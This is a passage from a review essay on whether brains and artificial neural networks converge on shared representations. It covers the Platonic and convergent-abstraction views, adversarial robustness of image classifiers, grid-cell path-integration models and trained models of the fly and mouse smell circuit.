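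In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems about networks with nonlinear units. The usual units output zero when their summed input is negative, so their response has a kink. If one network's activity is a linear function of the other's in two neighbouring layers, the kinks in the two networks must coincide, because a linear map can't remove a kink, and so individual units must match. They also proved that agreement at the final layer spreads back through the earlier layers. They conclude that brains and networks will probably inevitably converge when the task is hard enough.

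The theorems are about minimal networks, which have only as many units as the task requires. If a task requires at least 60 units in a layer of 100, the first theorem guarantees that at least 60% of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 6%. Most brains and large networks are probably quite redundant, so the guarantee may be weak in the cases people care about. Matching units also don't guarantee matching kernels, because each unit of this type can have a different scale in the two networks, and changing the scales changes the distances.

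The second pressure is capacity. If one representation is best for a task, small networks may be unable to produce it and may learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to produce it. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists and that networks with different objectives would share it, which is much of what the hypothesis is supposed to establish.

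Greater capacity could also make networks less alike, because a huge network can fit the same data in many different ways. Huh and colleagues argue that a third pressure, a bias towards simple solutions, counteracts this. They attribute the bias partly to developers, who often penalise large weights during training, and partly to deep networks themselves, which favour simple solutions even without this penalty. They also argue that the bias is stronger in larger networks.

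Whether a preference for simple models leads learners to agree depends on which kinds of model are allowed. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studied world models with hidden states that change in response to actions and produce observations. For some simple behaviours, models with the same behaviour can have structures that don't correspond even approximately. But for a large class of behaviours, the smallest linear models of nearly identical behaviour all map onto a common model, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes found a similar result for models in which the current state, the action and the observation determine the next state. Two learners that both prefer simple models could therefore still disagree if their models take different forms.

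### What the pressures predict for brains

Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly and suggest that brains resemble networks because both face similar tasks and data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) turns this into a prediction. If certain factors push networks towards an ideal representation, and brains share that representation, then each factor should also make networks more like brains.

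If the demands of tasks drive convergence, networks with broad, demanding training should resemble brains more than narrowly trained networks do. Animals should also resemble one another most in abilities that are hard for all of them, because evolution could have found many different solutions to an easy task.

If greater capacity pushes networks toward the same representations, larger networks should match brains better, and perhaps animals with large brains should have more similar representations than animals with small ones. Some of the best-known resemblances don't fit this. The fly-like compass developed in a network of only 100 units, and the centre-surround receptive fields developed in a deliberately narrow layer. Limited capacity seems to have helped cause the receptive fields, and the compass shows at least that a network doesn't need to be large to resemble a brain.

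The prediction from simplicity bias depends on what counts as simple. Long connections and spikes use a brain's resources, but standard training usually doesn't penalize a network for connection length or activity. Brains and networks may therefore favour different kinds of simplicity, and could settle on different representations even if they solve the same problem. If so, adding these penalties to a network's training should make its representations more like the brain's.

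### Limits that the authors concede

The assumption of bijective observation almost never holds. A photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence leaves out most of what a person sees during a total solar eclipse. Suppose the narrator on the coach writes "something white" for both ships and gulls. The language network must then give them the same vector. All four combinations of ship and gull in its kernel have the value log₂(24/16) + 1 ≈ 1.58, while the vision network's kernel has a mixture of 2s and 1s. More data or a larger language network would not remove this difference.

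Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version for such cases, in which the representations of two kinds of input can agree only to the extent that the inputs share information. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have very little in common, and special-purpose systems may do best with shortcuts that don't reflect reality at all.

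This restriction matters for animals, many of which are specialists. Bosch and colleagues point out that bees see ultraviolet but not red, which helps them find flowers, and they doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more data would develop human representations. On the Platonic view, differences between capable learners are mostly errors that should shrink as the learners improve, but Bosch and colleagues regard many of these differences as adaptations that would persist.

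Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that convergence among AI systems may have social causes. Developers often want their systems to reason like people, and they choose designs that run well on the available hardware. These choices could make networks more alike even if the structure of the world did not.

### Is the shared kernel a model of reality?

Even if every capable network had the same kernel, that kernel might not describe reality. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that nothing in the mathematics requires it to. A kernel only relates inputs to one another, and the derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic. In the coach example, the kernel depends on how often cows and tractors appear together along one route. If a farmer moves the cows to the seafront, the kernel changes even though the cows are the same. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper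 proposes instead that vision and language match because people use them together in shared practices, and that the common geometry will change as those practices do.

The example also shows how a kernel can differ from a set of concepts. People would group cows and gulls as animals, but in this kernel the cow is closer to the tractor than to the gull. Richer data would bring cows and gulls closer, since both eat, move and have young, but the geometry would still depend on which things tend to appear together.

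Another objection is that similarity doesn't determine what a representation is about. Swapping cow with ship and tractor with gull leaves every number in the kernel the same, so one can't tell from the kernel which vector stands for cows. Large kernels are usually less symmetrical, so this problem may be manageable in practice. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment that matched ten categories of images with their names with up to 100% accuracy, using only the similarities within each modality.

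*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a problem that a larger kernel would not solve. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in poor light. The activity might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or dogs and badly lit horses, or even the pattern of light that both produce. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Even if two networks had identical kernels, including the response to the horse, it would remain unclear what the activity represents in either network.

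One answer, teleosemantics, is that content depends on function. On this view, the pattern represents dogs if evolution or learning has given it the function of helping the system deal with dogs. To find out whether it has that function, researchers would have to study how the rest of the network uses the pattern and when that use leads to success, which comparing kernels does not measure.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations share a structure but deny that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. The word "dragon" is close to the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours, even though dragons don't exist. Other shared distinctions may depend on the observer. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, the same water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Ramidi and Scharp attribute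 the shared structure to the fact that people produce both texts and images, so things that go together in human experience also go together in both.

The dragon argument is less damaging than it looks, because a statistical model of the world can include the fact that people write about dragons and serpents in the same stories without implying that dragons exist. Huh and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could treat the joint distribution of observations as the Platonic reality, with no further state of the world behind it. But this defence removes most of what made the hypothesis Platonic, because networks would then be converging on the statistics of their data.

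Their colour example supports the same conclusion. The standard colour space is based on human perception, and ordinary cameras record colour in three channels chosen to suit human eyes. Agreement between photographs, colour words and human judgements is therefore good evidence that humans share a view of colour, but it is little evidence of how a bee would arrange the same colours.

A conditional version of the claim survives these objections. Learners with similar objectives should develop similar geometries to the extent that the same things co-occur in their data and their inputs carry the same information. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) would narrow the claim further, to agreement about near neighbours, while Shi and colleagues consider convergence of the whole geometry an open question. Even the conditional version predicts, surprisingly, that a network trained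 only on text and one trained only on images will partly agree. It predicts much less agreement between a mouse and an image classifier, because a mouse has different needs and sees the world from much nearer the ground than a person holding a camera.

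## The convergent abstraction view: shared pressures produce shared concepts

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposed the convergent abstraction view in the forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* in May 2026. On this view, a mouse's needs and its height above the ground are a large part of the explanation for why representations agree, rather than details that should gradually matter less with more capacity and data, as the Platonic view holds. Agreement that comes from similar pressures and environments can be real and useful but still disappear when the learner's design or training changes.

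### Sharks, dolphins and squid

Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have very similar bodies, although their ancestors were very different. All of them needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the laws of hydrodynamics are the same for every swimmer. Biologists call this convergent evolution. Squid also hunt in water, but they look nothing like sharks. The shark's shape depends on (biologists say "is contingent on") a backbone, which evolved only once and which squid lack.

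A feature can therefore be both convergent and contingent. Someone who had only seen sharks and dolphins might well conclude that water alone determines their shape, overlooking the vertebrate body plan they share. Comparisons between artificial networks carry a similar risk. Most of these networks have similar layers and training algorithms, and learn from data that people produced, so the concepts they share may depend partly on those similarities.

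Kulveit thinks learning is enough like evolution for the same reasoning to apply. Learners should converge when they have similar data, pressures and goals, and when only a limited range of solutions would work. Abstractions can also be contingent on other abstractions, since a learner may need the right low-level concepts before it can form a higher-level one.

### Which pressures and which environments?

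The most universal pressure on Kulveit's list is the need to save computation. It rewards compression, which means describing the same things with fewer bits. Arithmetic is a form of compression, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for sheep and for coins.

Representing a video as moving objects can greatly reduce the data needed to store it. Suppose a ball that covers 1,000 pixels crosses the screen in 100 frames. Storing the ball's pixels for every frame takes 100,000 values, while storing them once, plus two coordinates per frame, takes 1,200. Kulveit expects brains, vision networks and even the programs that compress video to share some abstraction of an object moving through space.

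Kulveit divides the shared environment into four levels: physics, scale, sensors and human data. For example, the concepts that aliens landing on Earth share with us should depend on which of these levels they share. Any aliens should have arithmetic, geometry, and concepts of approximate objects and causes, because they live in the same physical universe. If they live at roughly the human scale of metres, seconds and kilograms and act in similar surroundings, they should also have concepts like "liquid", "container" and "tool". They would probably need to study Earth or learn from human data to acquire concepts like "chair", "money" and "promise".

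By this reasoning, almost any animal or machine that navigates should represent its heading, but few should have the concept of a promise. Kulveit adds that alien minds already exist in the form of AI systems, and that networks trained on raw photographs learn about apples. But photographs are human data too, so this is weak evidence of what physics alone would produce.

### Classifiers trained on several resolutions

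Kulveit's main case is about how image classifiers go wrong. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about most photographs, but someone who knows its weights can calculate a tiny change to each pixel that makes the classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster, while people still see an apple. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

A simplified classifier shows why ordinary tests miss this disagreement. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the score for "toaster" is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves each value by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √3,072 × 0.01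 × 8/255 ≈ 0.02. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they have a similar weakness. Two learners can therefore agree on every photograph in a test set, and on noisy versions of those photographs, and still disagree badly on inputs that an attacker has optimised.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggested that classifiers differ from people partly because they learn from single, sharp images. Human eyes constantly make small movements, and they see less detail and colour away from the centre of gaze, so the brain receives a stream of slightly different versions of the same object. To imitate this, Fort and Lakshminarayanan did the following:

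1. They made four versions of each image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarged them all to the same size.
2. They added random noise to each version, shifted it by up to 3 pixels and slightly changed its contrast and colour.
3. They stacked the four versions into one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3, and trained a classifier to label the whole stack. The classifier had already learned from a large collection of photographs.

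They also used the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the activity in most earlier layers still indicates a dog. So they trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the predictions with a rule that stops any one layer from dominating.

They then ran a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The new input format alone gave 41% accuracy on a dataset with 10 classes and 25% on one with 100 classes. Combining the layers within each model and then combining three such models raised accuracy to 72% and 48%. In a separate test at the same attack strength, averaging the scores of ten ordinary classifiers gave roughly 0%.

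Kulveit is more interested in what the altered pictures look like. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed much larger changes, up to half the full range, turning a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. An elephant became a dinosaur by turning green and growing spikes. When they started from a plain grey image and optimised it towards a class, their model produced recognisable pictures, while an ordinary classifier produced patterns that looked like noise. Two other classifiers correctly labelled their model's picture of an apple, but only the classifier used to generate each of the other "apples" labelled it as one.

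Kulveit concludes that networks trained on images from the internet converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but that this depends on an architecture that has to handle several scales.

### How much the case supports

The robustness was much weaker than it first seemed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the random noise and the rule for combining layers had made it hard for standard attacks to find the right direction in which to change an image. They averaged over the noise, designed their attacks on a version with a simpler combining rule, and tested the resulting images on the real model. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% with 10 classes and from 48% to 14% with 100.

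Their first version reported accuracy near zero, but a bug let the changes grow to as much as 20 times the permitted size. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, described the bug and gave a preliminary figure of over 20% for a stronger model with 100 classes. Even on Fort's figure, small changes make the model wrong most of the time.

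Zhang and colleagues also found that only some of the changes made sense to people, and they warned that a model isn't necessarily robust just because its changes make sense. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two images altered within the 8/255 limit and gave them a short list of labels. The audience mostly chose "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea, as the model had. Two images and a short list of labels are limited evidence, but they suggest that some successful attacks change what people see.

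It's also doubtful that architecture made the difference. Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the network's first layer to accept 12 channels and its last layer to match the number of classes, but left the rest of the design alone. They mainly changed the network's input, which on Kulveit's own list is closer to a change of sensors. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that a single sharp image is a poor view of the world, and that a better view brought the network closer to the natural concept.

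In another experiment in the same paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised images against seven ordinary classifiers at once, but built each change as a sum of changes at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, with random shifts and noise. People could recognise the resulting images. Ordinary classifiers must therefore have learned a good deal about what objects look like, alongside patterns that people ignore. How human-like a network's concept appears depends partly on how one searches for examples of it. The study is good evidence that agreement on natural images can hide large differences, but weaker evidence that human-like concepts require a particular architecture.

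### Are the important pressures universal?

One commenter on Kulveit's post, who favours the natural abstraction view, argues that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. The commenter concedes that if learners had to share more than this to converge, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be worth caring about.

Another defender gave more specific conditions in a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, the earlier forum post that introduced the colour camera and the 6 × 6 board of pixels. On this account, learners must share most of their environment to converge. They don't need similar senses, but the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Learners don't need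 similar goals or constraints either, as long as these reward general-purpose abilities and the learners acquire them. If such learners still failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis.

Kulveit also treats the pressure to limit computation as nearly universal, and accepts natural latents as one important source of convergence. Both sides expect capable learners to share arithmetic and the idea of a body in space. The remaining disagreement is about whether generally capable learners with different designs and goals will share most of their other concepts, and whether those concepts will still match under strong optimisation. Kulveit's main concern is that an AI system's moral concepts might match human ones only in ordinary cases.

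The defender's reply makes it harder to use brains as evidence. A fly and a network of 100 units are both very far from being general-purpose learners. The natural abstraction hypothesis allows them to resemble each other, since narrow learners may use the same few natural abstractions, but it doesn't firmly predict that they will.

Human concepts could also spread to learners that don't share human goals. Another commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that if the top-and-bottom player and the rim-and-middle player shared one board, each would need the other's categories to predict which pixels would flip. Similarly, a language model may need the concept of a promise because it has to predict text by people who make promises. This fits both views, because other people's goals are then part of the learner's environment.

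The convergent view has its own weakness, because nobody has defined how similar two learners' pressures must be for them to converge. Its defenders can therefore explain any result afterward by saying that the pressures were similar enough or too different. To be testable, the view has to predict which abstractions a given change in pressures will disrupt.

*Abstractions are not Natural* reports a suggestion from Alex, a researcher who discussed the idea with its author, that small changes to a learner's goals may alter its abstractions only slightly, and that altering them a lot may require vastly different goals. Researchers could then measure how far they have to change a learner's goals before an abstraction disappears. An abstraction that survived under all but bizarre goals would be natural in a useful sense, while one that disappeared after a minor change would be convergent only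 within a narrow range. The two views would then differ mainly in where they expect most human concepts to fall on this scale.

### What each view predicts

A sceptic could reject all three accounts and argue that modellers put the structure in through the outputs they ask for, the penalties they apply during training and the results they choose to report. This explanation applies only to artificial networks, but without them the case for convergence would rest on animals, whose similarities could be inherited from common ancestors.

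The table compares the predictions of the four views. Nobody has worked out all of these predictions in detail, so some entries are extrapolations. Optimisation has two rows because training a network for longer is different from searching for inputs that expose a disagreement.

| What changes | Natural abstractions | Platonic representations | Convergent abstractions | Modellers put the structure in |
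|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Abstractions change only where the new environment has different natural latents | The shared geometry changes with what occurs together | Abstractions that depend on the changed part of the environment change, and others survive | Little changes if the modeller's other choices stay the same |
| Architecture | General, capable learners keep the same variables, though they may encode them differently | Differences shrink as networks become more capable | Some abstractions survive and others disappear | The structure disappears after small changes to seemingly minor settings |
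| Physical constraints, such as energy or the number of cells | Tighter limits leave a learner with fewer of the same abstractions | Tighter limits make learners less alike | Learners with the same limits become more alike, and those with different limits less | The structure appears only under the constraints the modeller chose |
| More training and capacity | Learners use more of the same set of abstractions | Learners become more alike | Learners become more alike only if they still face similar pressures | Networks show no general trend towards brains |
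| A harder search for inputs that expose disagreement | Disagreements about natural abstractions become rare among highly capable learners | Disagreements become harder to find as networks improve | Disagreements remain easy to find, even between learners that agree on ordinary inputs | The resemblance fails outside the tests the modeller chose |

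## Does the task produce the structure? Grid cells and the smell circuit

Brain-like structure in a network should survive most changes to seemingly minor settings if the task produces it, but disappear after such a change if the modellers put it there. Researchers have tested this for grid cells and the smell circuit, with rather different results.

### Networks that track their position

Dorrell and Whittington list four facts that a full account of grid cells has to explain:

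1. Each cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice.
2. Grid cells form modules. The cells in a module have identical lattices, shifted so that together they cover the whole room.
3. Each animal has a handful of modules, with different spacings.
4. A neighbouring layer of cortex contains conjunctive cells, which fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

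The groups of three and four cells in the twelve-spot corridor were one-dimensional modules.

For *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained a network of 100 units to give an animal's *x* and *y* coordinates from its speed and direction at each moment. Training penalised errors, large weights and high activity. Some units became active at locations that formed a regular lattice. The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in a triangular or hexagonal one, whereas rats have hexagonal grids even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats have usually lived in rooms of several shapes, and that a rat raised in a single square box might develop square grids too. They also found that units tuned to the walls developed before the grid-like ones, as the corresponding cells do in young rats.

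In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a much larger network, whose output encoded position as the activity of simulated place cells. During training they randomly switched off half the units in one layer, a technique called dropout. The grids disappear without dropout, and a later analysis found that the reported patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

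In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) obtained much clearer hexagons and explained them mathematically. Their network's output also represented its position through simulated place cells. Each place cell was most active at one spot and inhibited in a ring around it, like the centre-surround cells of the eye. Its target activity was a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one (a difference of Gaussians). The activity of the inner units could not be negative.

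### How hexagons arise

Each output is a weighted sum of the inner units' activities, so the inner units must supply patterns that add up to the target place fields. Any pattern across a room is a sum of waves of different lengths. A network with limited resources does best if its units supply the waves that are strongest in the place fields.

For a single Gaussian bump of width *σ*, the strength of a wave with wavenumber *k* is proportional to e^(−*σ*²*k*²/2). (The wavenumber is 2π divided by the wavelength.) This is largest at *k* = 0, which is a flat pattern, so no particular wavelength stands out. Now take a narrow bump of width *σ*₁ and subtract a wider one of width *σ*₂ with the same total volume. The strength becomes

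e^(−*σ*₁²*k*²/2) − e^(−*σ*₂²*k*²/2).

At *k* = 0 the two terms cancel. For very short waves both are close to zero. In between there is a peak, at

*k*² = 2 ln(*σ*₂²/*σ*₁²) / (*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²).

If the widths are 12 cm and 24 cm, *k* is about 8 per metre and the best wavelength is about 78 cm. The choice of place fields therefore determines a spacing before the network learns anything about navigation.

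Hexagons come from the rule against negative activity. The wavelength alone doesn't produce them, because a wave of this length is equally useful in every direction. A wave is negative over half its length, so a unit has to add a constant to keep its activity from going below zero, and the constant doesn't help build place fields. A single wave runs from −1 to 1 and needs a constant of 1. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice that runs from −2 to 2 and needs a constant of 2. But three waves at 60° to one another, with their crests aligned, run from −1.5 to 3 and need a constant of only 1.5, which is half as much per wave.

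After lifting, the useful waves account for 20% of the power (the average of the squared activity) in the square lattice, 33% in the single wave and 40% in the hexagonal lattice, so the hexagonal lattice wastes the least power. Dordek and colleagues gave roughly this explanation in 2016, and Sorscher and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the way triplets of waves interact.

### Eleven thousand networks

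Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks that learn path integration form grids. They trained over 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres across, varying the architecture, the units' response function, the training algorithm, the penalties, the random starting weights and the form of the output. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. It counted as having grids if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

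The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned the navigation task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like units. These figures depend on which settings are included, so they don't measure how likely navigation is to produce grids in general. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had already worked, so the 10% is probably higher than a broader search would find.

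The form of the output mattered most. Networks that output *x* and *y* coordinates, a distance and an angle, or plain Gaussian place fields learned to navigate but formed no grids. Grids appeared only with some centre-surround outputs. The earlier papers described a narrow and a wide bump of equal height, but their code used a different formula, which roughly equalises the bumps' volumes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on bumps of equal height, as the papers had described, the grids disappeared. In the wave calculation, a bump that is twice as wide and equally high has four times the volume, so the two no longer cancel at *k* = 0, and the flat pattern is again the strongest.

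They then searched the range of height ratios in which Sorscher's theory allows grids. Only one run out of 1,086 did better than the original formula, and two more runs with the same settings but different random starts did poorly. The theory correctly predicted that networks outside this range would fail, but it also predicted that most networks inside it would succeed, which they didn't.

Even the successful networks did not reproduce all four facts. Each learned a single module, whose spacing depended on the place-field width the modeller chose. Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and many have more than one field. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks still navigated well but no longer formed grids.

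Another team had reported that networks of this type predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as another mouse's activity does. This is puzzling if the networks have few realistic grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the best-scoring networks predict well because their activity varies in more dimensions, which gives a regression more independent signals to combine. They found that networks with higher-dimensional activity tended to score better across architectures, but they call this evidence preliminary.

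### The replies

Sorscher and colleagues wrote a rebuttal. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, also state that nonnegative activity and centre-surround outputs are essential. On this view, a network with other outputs is not a counterexample, because under the theory it shouldn't form grids. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it concedes that path integration alone isn't enough. The question is then whether grid cells in the brain have to produce outputs of this kind.

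The critics answered twice. In one answer, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked two of the theory's assumptions against recordings of real place cells. After looking at single cells and at the whole population, they concluded that neither assumption is likely to hold.

Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings rules out the theory, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the absence of centre-surround place cells a more serious problem. Plain Gaussians fit real place cells better than centre-surround shapes do, and there is currently no evidence for the link between place cells and grid cells that the theory requires.

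### What does produce grids

The review nevertheless concludes that the field largely agrees on an explanation. Grid cells encode position well, in a form that an animal can update from its own movements and that stays within biological limits, mainly low and nonnegative activity. Removing any of these requirements produces something other than grid cells.

Without path integration, the most efficient code usually consists of place cells. Some coding objectives do produce hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30° from each other, whereas the lattices in a real module share one orientation. A module is a poor design if only position coding matters, because every cell in it responds identically at two places one lattice step apart. Lattices with different orientations would distinguish those places.

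Path integration makes the shared lattice worthwhile. Let *g*(*x*) be the pattern of activity at position *x*. Dorrell and Whittington's own model requires that for every movement Δ*x* there is one set of weights *W*(Δ*x*) such that

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *W*(Δ*x*) *g*(*x*) at every position *x*.

A module of grid cells meets this requirement easily, because a step north always shifts activity from a given cell to the same neighbour, wherever the animal is. A network whose cells had randomly scattered fields would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

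Multiple modules also require what Dorrell and Whittington call a nonlinear objective. A linear objective keeps rewarding a network for pushing two activity patterns apart even when they are already easy to distinguish. Their nonlinear objective instead penalises each pair of positions by e^(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the distance between the two patterns. If *σ* is 1, increasing *d* from 1 to 2 cuts the penalty from 0.61 to 0.14, but increasing it from 4 to 5 cuts it by less than 0.001. Training therefore mainly separates pairs that are still hard to distinguish, and a second module can help with these. In the corridor, for example, the group of three cells can't distinguish spot 1 from spot 4, but the group of four can.

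The table shows which code Dorrell and Whittington found best when neurons are scarce. When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, plain place cells are best in all four cases.

| | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear objective | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear objective | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

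The reviewers know of only two models in which several modules are the best solution without the modeller imposing them. One is their own, so they are not neutral judges. The other is by Schaeffer and several colleagues, who used the same nonlinear objective. This group had criticised the earlier networks, so it is a good sign that they reached a similar answer.

### Grid cells that the network doesn't need

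Even when a standard network forms a module of neat hexagonal grids, it may not use them for path integration. Two teams that Dorrell and Whittington cite looked inside such networks and found that path integration seemed to rely on band-like units, which are active along parallel stripes across the room. The networks could still track their position without the grid cells.

Chu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the network splits two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional problems and handles each with a ring of cells much like the compass circuit. Cells that track movement in only one direction have striped fields. On their account, the network then combines the stripes into hexagons because the centre-surround outputs favour that pattern.

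The brain appears to work differently. In mice, removing one type of glutamate receptor from the region disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. In the leading theory of the brain's mechanism, conjunctive cells push a bump of activity across the module. Estimates of the connections between the two layers match the shifted wiring the theory predicts. No one has yet found a trained network that uses conjunctive grid cells this way.

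Single units in the network are therefore tuned like cells in the brain, but the network uses a different algorithm. This seriously weakens grid cells as evidence of a shared solution. Lindsay's warning about object-selective units applies even more strongly here, because these units match a well-known cell type and still contribute little to the task.

### The smell circuit in flies and mice

For smell, researchers can compare the wiring itself. The mouse's circuit has the same layout as the fly's, with one receptor type per sensory neuron and separate glomeruli for each type, but it has about 1,000 receptor types instead of 50. The mouse's counterpart to the Kenyon cells is the piriform cortex, which has about a million neurons. Each piriform neuron receives input from perhaps 40 to 100 glomeruli, apparently at random, compared with about 4 to 10 for a Kenyon cell.

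The circuits also differ. For example, neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex excite one another, while the connections among Kenyon cells probably don't serve that function.

Wang and colleagues tested whether training would produce the shared part of this layout. They invented a million odours, each a list of 50 random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each receptor type's response. They then picked 200 more random odours as prototypes and assigned two to each of 100 classes. Each odour belonged to the class of its nearest prototype. They used two prototypes per class because a network could learn single-prototype classes without the intermediate layers.

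The network had layers of 50 receptor types, 500 sensory neurons, 50 projection neurons (the cells that carry signals out of the glomeruli), 2,500 Kenyon cells and 100 outputs. After training, it classified about 75% of new odours correctly, compared with 1% by chance. Its wiring, initially all-to-all, had come to match the fly's. Each sensory neuron received input from one receptor type, and each projection neuron received input from about ten sensory neurons of the same type, forming the equivalent of a glomerulus. Each Kenyon cell kept only a few inputs, and these were no more alike from cell to cell than shuffled inputs would be.

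In another experiment, the researchers kept changing the classes and let only the connections from Kenyon cells to outputs adjust quickly, as in a fly that learns new associations. The other connections evolved over many such episodes. Kenyon cells again ended up with about five inputs.

### What the modellers built in

Several of Wang and colleagues' choices could have produced the match, and they varied most of them:

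- **Excitatory connections.** The weights up to the Kenyon cells could not be negative. This mattered most. When the researchers allowed negative weights onto the projection neurons, the network classified odours just as well but formed no proper glomeruli.
- **The number of cells.** With too few Kenyon cells or projection neurons, projection neurons mixed several receptor types and accuracy fell. With more than 50 projection neurons, some again mixed types, but silencing these hardly affected accuracy.
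- **The number and order of layers.** The researchers also trained a network with 2,500 units that could decide how many to use at each processing step. It used about 50 at the second step and nearly all of them at the third. When they gave it an extra step, it mostly just copied the activity of the 50 units forward.
- **Pruning.** During training they set weak connections to zero. The sparse wiring also appeared without this.
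- **Independent receptors.** In the main task, the response of one receptor revealed nothing about the others. Glomeruli also formed when the responses were correlated.

A small example shows why it matters that the connections are excitatory. Suppose two receptors respond independently and equally strongly, and two projection neurons receive them with weights (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*). The correlation between the two neurons is proportional to *ac* + *bd*. If no weight can be negative, this is zero only when the neurons share no receptor. If weights can be negative, many pairs of neurons that mix both receptors are also uncorrelated, such as those with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Wang and colleagues argue that uncorrelated signals let the Kenyon cells represent odours in as many dimensions as possible, which makes classes easier to learn.

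So the modellers did build in an essential assumption. But it is true of the animals, whose neurons at these stages excite the next layer, and it doesn't specify glomeruli. The centre-surround place cells in the grid models have no such independent support.

The match in the number of inputs per Kenyon cell is harder to interpret. Both the fixed task and the changing one gave about the right number for a fly. Wang and colleagues then trained networks with 25 to 200 receptor types and extrapolated to the mouse's 1,000. With *N* receptor types, the fixed task gave about 0.37*N*^0.82 inputs per cell, or 106 for a mouse, which is close to the top of the estimated range. The changing task gave 2.84*N*^0.12, or 7. The changing task is more lifelike, because flies and mice both have to learn new smells, but its prediction for the mouse is worse. The researchers point out that they tried only one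 form of learning. Even so, the mouse result makes the match in the fly less convincing.

"Unstructured" may also be too simple a description of the fly. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* found that responses in the mushroom body, where the Kenyon cells are, differed from those a randomly connected network would produce. Odours from similar natural sources tended to evoke similar responses. The artificial network could not have learned this, because its odours were random numbers with no natural sources.

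### The same circuit without a classification task

A newer model replaces the task altogether. Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding*, asked which circuit would preserve the most information about the odours in the air. This is an efficient-coding model, in which the circuit conveys as much information as it can within biological limits. Their simulated air contained many chemicals, most of them absent at any given moment, with concentrations that varied enormously. In their model, the sensory neurons' activity is

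*r* = *φ*(*EWc*) + noise,

where *c* lists the concentrations, *W* gives each receptor's sensitivity to each chemical, *E* gives the mix of receptors on each neuron, and *φ* is a curve that levels off when the signal is strong. A third matrix, *G*, connects neurons to glomeruli.

They optimised these one at a time, starting with *W*. All entries had to be positive, and each neuron had a fixed total to divide among receptor types. With the 21 receptor types of a fly larva, the best receptors responded to many chemicals, and their sensitivities spanned about six orders of magnitude, as in the real larva. Each neuron started with a random mixture of receptor types and ended up with one. In further simulations, neurons with the same receptor converged on the same glomerulus, which averages out their noise.

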